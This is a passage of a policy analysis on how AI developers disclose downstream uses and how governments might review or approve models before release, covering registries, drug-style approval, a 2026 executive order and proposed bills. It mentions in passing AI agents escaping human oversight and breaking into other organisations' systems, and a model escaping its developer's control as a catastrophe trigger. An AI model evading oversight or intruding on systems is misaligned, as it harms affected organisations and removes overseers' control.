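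The researchers also used an AI agent to search for information about the six companies that hadn't written reports. It did especially well on the downstream indicators, finding relevant material that the human team had missed for 3 to 14 indicators per company. People still had to check what it found, because some of it only looked relevant. The agent's results suggest that some facts about downstream use are public but scattered across many pages, and that developers could help by putting them in one place.

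The average overall score fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025, but that is weak evidence that companies became more secretive about downstream use, because the researchers had replaced more than half of the indicators and made others stricter. In the impact group, they kept only the indicator on a developer's own products from earlier editions. A clearer sign of reluctance is that 30% of the companies contacted agreed to write reports in 2025, compared with 74% the year before, according to the project's summary page, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025).

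The scores are also more than a year old, so they don't measure what developers published about the models of autumn 2026. They cover each company's flagship model in May 2025, such as OpenAI's o3 and Claude 4, and the researchers finished gathering evidence before the Commission could enforce the AI Act.

### Launch posts and system cards in autumn 2026

OpenAI named Astra's partners in the launch post and described the model's tests and safeguards in a separate system card. A company considering Devin could learn from the post that Devin would run on Astra, and from the card how Astra behaved in OpenAI's tests. To judge Devin itself, the company would still have to ask Cognition what Devin can do without approval and which safeguards apply to it.

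The appendix on dots, OpenAI's always-on agents, connected a product to its risks. It came out after the model but with the product, which is what mattered to people deciding whether to use dots. Developers could also publish a short appendix whenever a major outside integration starts.

Anthropic also named customers such as Jump Trading when it released Fable 5.2 in November. Their use of the model is some evidence that it works for demanding customers, but without a description of that use, it is very weak evidence about risk. Anthropic also said it won't retire the model before a certain date, which was more useful to a company planning its next year.

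Customers in a launch post are also a biased sample, because they liked the model and agreed to appear. A hospital that tested the model and rejected it won't be included. A researcher who estimated where a model would be used by counting the sectors in a launch post would probably overestimate software and finance and underestimate public services.

### Project Glasswing

Anthropic named partners more informatively in April 2026, when it announced Project Glasswing. It had decided not to make Claude Mythos Preview generally available because the model was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Instead, it gave selected organisations access so that they could find and fix flaws in important software before attackers had similar tools.

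Anthropic named 11 launch partners, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. It also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, but described them as a group instead of naming them. The named partners were about a fifth of the participants.

The announcement named the organisations with early access to a dangerous capability and explained what they were supposed to do with it and why nobody else could use it. This gave outsiders reasons to act, which an ordinary customer list seldom does. A software company left off the list could ask to join, and a legislator could ask why a bank was on it.

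The list also had promotional value, since an endorsement from a direct competitor such as Google is especially valuable. The partners on it used the model, but their products didn't depend on it. If Anthropic had withdrawn the model after a month, the partners would have found fewer flaws, but their clouds, phones and bank accounts would have kept working. The list didn't show whether any partner had come to rely on the model for its routine security checks, so anyone who wanted to know would have had to ask.

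Glasswing also shows why some names are easier to publish than others. Microsoft and Apple were already well known to maintain critical software, so naming them gave attackers almost no new information. The maintainer of a small but widely used open-source project might have good reason to stay out of the announcement, particularly while still repairing the flaws the model had found. The model's developer can then publish the category and give the name to a government agency in confidence.

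### Turning a customer list into a disclosure

A developer could make its customer lists much more useful by adding information it often already has. Under each endorsement, it could state what the model does in the product, whether the model acts without approval, and whether the developer has tested the model in that kind of setting. For Devin, this might take three lines, and Cognition would have to agree to them. A company willing to advertise its use of a model should usually be willing to describe that use.

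The launch post should omit the customer's fallback and replacement time, for the security reasons given earlier. A developer that follows the European code could put them in its Model Report, where they fit under the description of expected use. In California, the three lines could go into the system card that serves as the transparency report. Neither step requires a new law, but without one the developer can still choose which customers to mention.

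## Notification, review and approval before release

A law requiring developers to disclose planned uses would also have to specify what officials can do about them. They might only be able to read the disclosure, or they might also be able to test the model, delay its release or bar its use in hospitals. These options have very different consequences, especially when officials respond late or not at all, though people often call all of them "review".

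### Five forms of oversight

Suppose the developer in the invented example tells an authority, three weeks before release, that a support platform will run on its new model and that three of the platform's 200 clients are pharmacies. What the authority can do next depends on the kind of oversight:

| Form of oversight | What the authority can do with the information | If it does nothing |
|---|---|---|
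| Notification | Warn the health agency, ask questions and prepare for an outage | The release goes ahead |
| Registration | Reject an incomplete entry, and find the pharmacies later if something goes wrong | The release goes ahead once the developer has filed, unless the registry has to issue a number first |
| Review | Test the model on questions about medicines and recommend changes | The release goes ahead when the review period ends, if it has an end |
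| Approval of the model | Withhold consent until the developer improves its filter for medical questions | Nobody gets the model, including the 197 clients that aren't pharmacies |
| Approval of each application | Hold back the pharmacies' assistants and let the other products launch | Each product that needs approval waits, but the model is available for everything else |

If an approval law treats silence as consent, a slow authority can't block a release by accident. But a review without a deadline can hold up a release, because a developer that wants government contracts may not dare to release a model while officials are still reviewing it.

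The EU's Model Report is a notification. Developers who follow the EU's code of practice have to send it to the AI Office, but they don't need the office's consent before releasing the model. China has separate procedures for models and for some of the applications built on them.

### Model registries

*AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) proposes national databases of frontier models. A developer would have to register a model before deploying it publicly, but wouldn't need a licence or have to meet mandatory standards. Other companies would have to check that a model was registered before using it. The government could fine a non-compliant developer a percentage of its annual turnover.

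The proposal relies more on users than on fines to enforce registration. If businesses may use only registered models, a developer that skips registration loses most of its customers.

The summary of the proposal lists 11 kinds of information for the registry, including the model's size, its training data, the results of the developer's tests, whether the weights are open, and "a description of the functions of the model". It does not list planned integrations, customers or dependent services. However, McKernon and colleagues describe registries in general as containing details of a model's deployment, so an entry for planned integrations would fit that description.

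Some of the registries cited as precedents cover use more fully. The EU's chemicals regulation, REACH, requires companies that make or import more than a tonne of a substance a year to register it and give details of its use. The most worrying substances also need special authorisation. The US registry of products containing nuclear material records limits on how people may use each product.

To limit paperwork, McKernon and colleagues would let developers maintain information on only the most capable models in each family, but a cheaper model in the same family may have far more services depending on it. Developers would confirm or update their entries twice a year, so an entry could lag the model's actual use by almost six months.

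The users' duty to check could fill much of this gap. If businesses had to identify themselves and state their purpose when they looked up a model, the registry would gradually build a list of its direct dependents. Companies preparing a product for release day would have to look up the model beforehand, so officials would learn of those products early. The pharmacies would appear on the list only if the duty also applied to businesses that get the model through a platform.

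### Approval modelled on medicines

In *Safe before sale* (2023), the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, proposed a system based on the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Developers would have to show a regulator that a general-purpose AI model was safe before they could sell it, and oversight would continue afterwards. In a system like this, the model would stay off the market if the regulator did nothing.

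Drug approval is a useful comparison because regulators approve a drug for particular conditions, and the manufacturer has to show that it is safe and effective for them. Doctors can often prescribe the drug for other conditions. If a regulator approved a model for "customer support", the pharmacy's delivery assistant would be within the approved use. A customer who asked it about ibuprofen would be using the model for something the regulator hadn't approved, without a doctor to judge whether this was sensible.

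A developer can't run a trial for every use of a general-purpose model. A regulator would have to choose between testing for dangers that arise in almost any use, such as help with building a weapon, and requiring separate evidence for a few critical uses. If it tested only for the general dangers, its approval would be of little use to a hospital deciding whether to let the model change prescriptions.

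The FDA's monitoring after approval may be easier to copy. McKernon and colleagues describe how the agency gives medical devices unique identifiers to track them throughout their life cycle, and collects reports of harm from patients, professionals and manufacturers. If each version of a model had such an identifier and every intermediary had to pass it on, the pharmacy would know which model its assistant used. It could then report a fault without persuading the platform to reveal its supplier.

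### OpenAI's review of GPT-3 applications

OpenAI has tried approving applications one at a time. When it opened GPT-3, an early language model, to outside companies in 2020, it let them experiment with the model but required them to pass a review before launching a product. OpenAI considered whether it supported the type of use proposed, how open-ended and risky the product was, who would use it, and how its maker planned to deal with misuse. A company that had not received a reply could not launch its product.

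OpenAI could therefore learn about a product before the public did, and could refuse it or ask for changes. The questions covered misuse but not what users would lose if the model disappeared.

OpenAI announced in March 2023 that it had dropped the review, and credited improvements in its automated monitoring. This makes sense for misuse, because monitoring can catch changes made to a product after a one-time review. The number of customers was also growing quickly, so reviewing every product would probably have become a bottleneck.

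Monitoring starts only when requests arrive, so it can't replace asking companies what they plan to launch. It also can't show whether a product has a fallback. When OpenAI stopped reviewing applications, it lost a routine way to collect the information needed for a pre-release disclosure.

OpenAI's experience is only a partial argument against government approval. OpenAI reviewed small, harmless products as well as risky ones, whereas a regulator could limit itself to critical services. A regulator also wouldn't earn money from approving products, as OpenAI did, though it would have less reason to hurry.

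### Executive Order 14409

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed the main US policy on review before release, *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026). The order directs several agencies to develop a classified test of models' cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

The order also calls for a voluntary framework through which developers can ask the government whether a model is covered, give officials access to it, and work with them to choose the "trusted partners" that will get it early. Officials get access for up to 30 days before the planned release to those partners.

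Under the order, officials can get a model up to 30 days before the partners do, though news accounts often describe this as 30 days before public release. If partners got a model two weeks before the public, officials could have it for up to 44 days before public release. Because 30 days is a maximum, a developer could offer five and still take part.

An earlier draft would have allowed up to 90 days. EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity* (2026) notes that industry representatives argued the longer period would slow product releases.

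The review section doesn't require disclosure of what products a model will run in, what those products will be able to do, or who will depend on them. Officials learn the names of some early users because they help choose them. The selection is meant to promote secure innovation and strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure, so officials might well ask these users how they will use the model, though the order doesn't require it.

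Another section could lead more organisations to depend on frontier models. It directs the Department of Homeland Security to make cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate, easier to get for operators such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. These organisations have few spare staff, so a small water company that came to rely on a model to find flaws in its systems might struggle to replace that model. The government would be well placed to record such cases because it would have arranged the access.

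The order rules out using the framework to create a mandatory licence or permit for releasing a model. It also gives developers no right to sue if officials break its terms. A developer whose review overran could legally release the model anyway, but would have to consider how the government might react.

OpenAI said within days that it would comply (Dent, 2026, *OpenAI Will Let The US Government Review Its AI Models Before Release*). Trevor Horwitz of the compliance firm TrustNet warned in TechTarget's *Trump AI order targets frontier model prerelease review* (2026) that taking part could become "an unofficial requirement". Others expected buyers to treat a completed review as a reason to trust a model. A hospital choosing an appointment system would be wrong to do so, because a test of cyber capabilities doesn't cover whether the model books appointments correctly.

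### The unpublished framework and GPT-5.6

The agencies had 60 days, until August 1, to finish the framework. Four days after the deadline, De Mooy reported that the White House intended to keep the framework secret. She also relayed reports that the administration had told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's AI testing body, to stop publishing its assessments of models.

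OpenAI began its staged release of GPT-5.6 in June, so officials were already influencing a release before the framework was due. The restricted period began with about 20 government-approved partners and lasted two weeks. De Mooy points out that nobody had defined when the review period started, what would justify extending it, or what would happen when it ended.

GPT-5.6 is the clearest public example of officials using information about a model's users to change its release. They decided which organisations got early access. But an approved bank might use the model to look for flaws in its own software or to answer customers, and those uses carry different risks. Published accounts of the release don't show whether officials asked about products, permissions or fallbacks.

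By August, about 100 organisations had access through the wider process, according to De Mooy, and the government had published no criteria for choosing them. The figure may include organisations that officials approved for other models, such as Mythos 5. She calls the list industrial policy without accountability and expects researchers, smaller firms and civil society groups will never have the standing to negotiate a place on it.

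De Mooy accepts that some review before release is reasonable, and her suggested rules would fix many of these problems. Each review would have a time limit, after which the developer could release the model unless the government invoked a specific legal power. Officials would choose from five outcomes: release, release with conditions, limited deployment, a delay of fixed length, or restriction under a named legal authority. They would give written reasons for their decision, and the developer could appeal to another part of government.

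She also wants the government to publish annual figures on how many models it reviewed, how long the reviews took and what it decided, and to give prompt public notice whenever a review leads to a restriction. The notice would help downstream companies most, because a company about to move its product to a new model would know that the launch might be late, even if the technical findings stayed classified.

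### Proposals from autumn 2026

Several newer proposals would make review mandatory. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* describes the American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on November 10. Before a covered model's first release, and again after substantial modifications, developers would have to give the NSA access to the model and information about its training, safety tests and deployment plans.

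The NSA would have 30 days, with a possible 30-day extension. The developer would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before deploying the model, which makes the process closer to an approval requirement than to ordinary review. If the government missed its deadline, the developer could deploy anyway.

Of these proposals, the one that requests "deployment plans" comes closest to asking for planned integrations. The phrase could cover the support platform and its pharmacies, or only the release date and channels. The review concerns serious cyber threats and chemical, biological and radiological weapons, so officials would probably be more interested in who gets the model than in who would struggle without it. A major new integration might not trigger another review if the model stayed the same.

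A Senate draft bill from September would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

Anthropic's draft bill would make it much harder to block a model. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that the government could halt a model only if officials could foresee it causing a disaster soon, with losses above $1 billion or more than 50 people dead or badly hurt. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. Even then, the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington, and no other federal agency could suspend the model.

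Anthropic's draft would require the government to show that a model is dangerous, which reverses the burden of proof in drug regulation, where a company has to show that its product is safe. Anthropic has an obvious interest in this change after the Fable 5 shutdown. Dependent services share some of that interest, because a court hearing would usually give them more warning.

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, a November 2026 policy paper with no named author, proposes stationing federal examiners inside the companies that develop the most advanced models. Several government bodies would first agree on a scale of hazard levels, similar to laboratory biosafety levels, and on the safeguards required at each. The examiners would have full access to facilities and models and check safeguards while the company was still building a model.

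An examiner inside the company would almost certainly hear about planned products. But the paper limits the examiners' work to national security and excludes "business decisions", and a contract to supply a support platform would probably count as one. The paper also sets out no procedure for approving the release of a civilian model, so it is unclear what would happen if an examiner objected or never finished a check.

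The paper is stricter about military and intelligence uses. AI for high-risk missions would need a documented risk assessment and independent tests before deployment. Contractors would have to tell the government about known risks, the limits of their tests and serious incidents. Here the proposal does depend on where people use the model. A hospital could reasonably ask for similar evidence.

In November, a panel convened by California's governor, Gavin Newsom, recommended requiring independent testing and giving the state power to order an emergency shutdown if a company refused to contain a dangerous system. Developers of large systems would also have to show that they can shut a model down, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026).

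A shutdown test like this should include the services that depend on the model. A developer can show that it can turn off a model in ten minutes and still not know what else will stop. An official considering an emergency order would make a better decision with a list of critical services and their fallbacks, and could warn those services first if there was time.

The UK House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) discusses gaps in regulation under ten headings, including safety evidence before release, the power to stop a model, and stronger safeguards for irreversible releases. None of the headings mentions the services that depend on a model, though the safety evidence could cover them.

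How much of this will become law is uncertain, and the federal review remains voluntary for now. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reported on December 4 that Democrats would have a new opportunity to regulate AI when they took control of Congress in January. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) judged in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that the form of their efforts was still unclear.

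### Whether reviewers learn where a model will be used

Most of these proposals would tell officials much more about what a model can do than about where people will use it:

| Proposal | What officials would learn about use | If officials do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| McKernon and colleagues' registry | The model's functions | The developer can release a registered model |
| Executive Order 14409 | Which trusted partners get early access | The developer can release the model |
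| American AI Security Act | Deployment plans, in unspecified detail | The developer can release the model after the deadline |
| Anthropic's draft bill | What the developer's public reports contain | The developer can release the model |
| *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* | Whatever examiners see inside the company, with business decisions out of scope | Unclear for civilian models |

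*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) similarly criticizes companies' safety frameworks and rules based on computing power. Both set out what developers must do as models become more capable, but say little about who downstream may obtain those capabilities. The paper proposes assigning people to tiers of access. This would help keep dangerous capabilities from the wrong users, but it wouldn't show which organizations, such as clinics, can't function without a harmless capability.

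The focus on capabilities is partly reasonable. Someone who wants to build a weapon won't appear in a list of planned integrations, so officials have to test what the model could do for that person. They can also run this test before the developer has signed any customers.

Officials can't learn from a capability test how much harm a delay or withdrawal would do. Under the American AI Security Act, for example, the NSA might recommend removing a feature on which a hospital group had already built a product. The agency would need to know about the hospital group to judge how quickly the developer should make the change.

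This information would be easy to add. A developer that submits a model for review could attach the confidential version of a disclosure like the one for the invented platform, and the reviewers could pass the entry on pharmacies to the health agency. De Mooy suggests considering a model's reach and release mode alongside capability tests when deciding which models to review. That decision should also take criticality into account.

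### The arguments over approval

The strongest reason to require approval is that some harms are irreversible. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups wrote to Senate leaders in September, after a summer when AI agents escaped human oversight and broke into other organisations' systems. They argued that voluntary transparency goes only as far as companies allow, and asked for binding government standards, mandatory independent audits and more examination of models before deployment.

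Approval also makes it clear who is responsible. If a regulator approves a release after reading that the model will issue refunds on its own, it can't later claim ignorance. The developer is also held to what it disclosed, because a false statement in an application is usually easier to punish than a vague sentence in a launch post. With notification, each side can blame the other, because the developer sent the report and the regulator had no power to act on it.

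Whether a review is worthwhile depends heavily on how long it delays the release. In the earlier calculation for the invented platform, finding a fault before release saved 1,800 client-days of rework, writing the report took 20 days, and the clients lost a combined 20 days for each day of delay. If the NSA used its full 60 days and the release had to wait throughout, the review would need a 68% chance of leading to a correction to save as much time as it took. With the 90 days in the draft executive order, the review could never save time overall, because the delay alone would take 1,800 client-days.

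Those figures leave out the harm that a review might prevent. Preventing one major cyberattack would be worth far more than releasing many support assistants on time. The figures also assume that nothing else is holding up the release. If officials can test the model while the developer finishes its own tests, a 30-day review may delay the release by only a few days. The calculation is therefore a good argument against long reviews of ordinary product faults but a weak one against short reviews of catastrophic risks.

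Delay also affects companies that aren't part of the review. TechTarget points out that developers plan launches months ahead and coordinate them with their customers' products. If officials extend their review on the Friday before a Monday release, a downstream developer may already have trained its staff and announced its product. A fixed deadline would help such companies more than a slightly shorter review that could end at any time.

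Officials' discretion is harder to limit when the evidence is secret. An official who refuses to approve a model can cite a classified test, and neither the developer nor the public can tell whether the real reason was political. The government could publish the kinds of capability that trigger a review without publishing the tests. De Mooy compares this with export controls, which have long had public thresholds for encryption and computing hardware while the government's assessment methods have stayed classified.

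Large developers will probably cope with approval more easily than small ones. Horwitz told TechTarget that they have more resources and more mature security programmes, and can better absorb the time a review takes. A start-up with one product and six months of funding can't comfortably wait 60 days for permission to sell it. It helps to apply the rules only to developers above a minimum size, as Anthropic's framework for its draft bill does. It covers only developers of very large models whose annual AI revenue is above $500 million or whose annual AI research budget is above $1 billion.

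However, a threshold based on money could exempt a small company whose model runs the dispatch systems of fifty ambulance services. It also doesn't remove the advantage that early access gives some downstream companies. The partners that got GPT-5.6 early had two weeks to build and test with it while their competitors could not.

Approval could matter most for models with downloadable weights, because refusing consent after the weights are published is too late, but it also has the least effect on them. A government can require a developer in its own country to get consent before publishing weights, but it can't require this of a developer abroad, whose files anyone can download. Two Chinese organisations, the safety organisation Concordia AI and the developer Z.AI, have jointly produced the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), but a framework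 that one developer adopts doesn't bind others.

A government can still regulate the people who use such a model. The China FIREWALL Act, another of Gottheimer's bills, would ban Chinese open-weight models from government devices and stop agencies from buying software that relies on them. Such a rule about applications can restrict the use of a model even if its developer never asked for permission. To enforce the ban, agencies would need something like a bill of materials that lists the models in each product.

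### Approving models or approving critical integrations

Approving a model once makes sense for dangers that exist however people access it. If a model can help an amateur make a biological weapon, it doesn't matter much whether that person uses it through a chat app or a support platform. One decision covers every channel, which is useful because few specialists are qualified to make it.

Approving integrations is better suited to dangers that come from a particular use. A health regulator could require evidence that a pharmacy's AI assistant handles questions about medicines safely, limit what it can change without a pharmacist, and check that the pharmacy has a fallback. The same rule would apply whether the pharmacy bought its model from OpenAI or downloaded one from a foreign developer.

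Requiring approval for every integration would create an unmanageable workload. In the earlier example, 50 platforms with 200 clients each would produce 10,000 applications for one developer's model. If a reviewer handled one application per day and worked 200 days a year, 50 full-time reviewers would be needed. If only critical integrations required approval, and these made up 1.5% of the total (the share of pharmacies among the invented platform's clients), 150 applications would remain. Four reviewers could handle them even if each application took five days.

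A regulator could save more time by approving a platform's standard configuration. If all the pharmacies on a platform used the same settings, the regulator would examine those settings once, and a pharmacy would need its own approval only if it gave the model more power than the standard configuration does.

Critical integrations can often wait for approval without delaying other clients. Suppose approval takes 30 days and a model has 200 clients, 50 of which plan to connect it to their order systems. If the whole model has to wait, the clients lose 600 days of work between them. If only those 50 need approval, the other 150 can start on release day. The 50 had planned to spend 30 days testing anyway, so a regulator that reviewed their integrations during testing would cause no extra delay.

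The main difficulty is deciding what counts as critical. The rule would be better based on the sector and on what the model can do without a person's approval than on how a company describes its product. Otherwise, a pharmacy could avoid the rule by calling its assistant a delivery tool. Under such a rule, an assistant that can change a prescription, make a large payment or control physical equipment would need consent.

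Regulators would also make many more decisions, which would give them more opportunities to favour one company over another. But each decision would matter less than a decision on a whole model, and similar cases would be easier to compare. If a regulator approved one pharmacy's assistant and rejected another with the same permissions, the second pharmacy would have good grounds for an appeal.

Changes to the model create a more serious problem, because a pharmacy with approval for the older model might need a new decision before switching. In the invented disclosure, the older model remains available for 90 days after release. If the regulator took 120 days to decide and silence counted as refusal, the pharmacy would have neither model for 30 days. If all 50 order-system clients were in that position, they would lose 1,500 client-days in total, and the regulator would have caused the kind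 of outage it was supposed to prevent.

Treating the regulator's silence as consent would avoid the outage, but would let an unexamined model handle prescriptions. A safer rule would require the developer to keep the older model running for approved critical services until the regulator decides, with a firm deadline for the decision. The developer would have to pay for the extra months, and might pass the cost on to those customers. If the older model had a dangerous fault, the regulator would need to let the pharmacies use the new one temporarily, perhaps with a pharmacist checking every change.

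Existing regulators are the natural choice for approving integrations because they already know the hospitals, banks and utilities, but they would need help assessing the models. A central body could test each frontier model once and share the results, so that a health regulator, for example, could focus on how a pharmacy uses the model. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* supports a similar division of responsibility for cybersecurity. It backs public institutions that evaluate models before deployment, and proposes requiring developers, hosting companies, companies that build products on the models, and users to each secure the systems they control.
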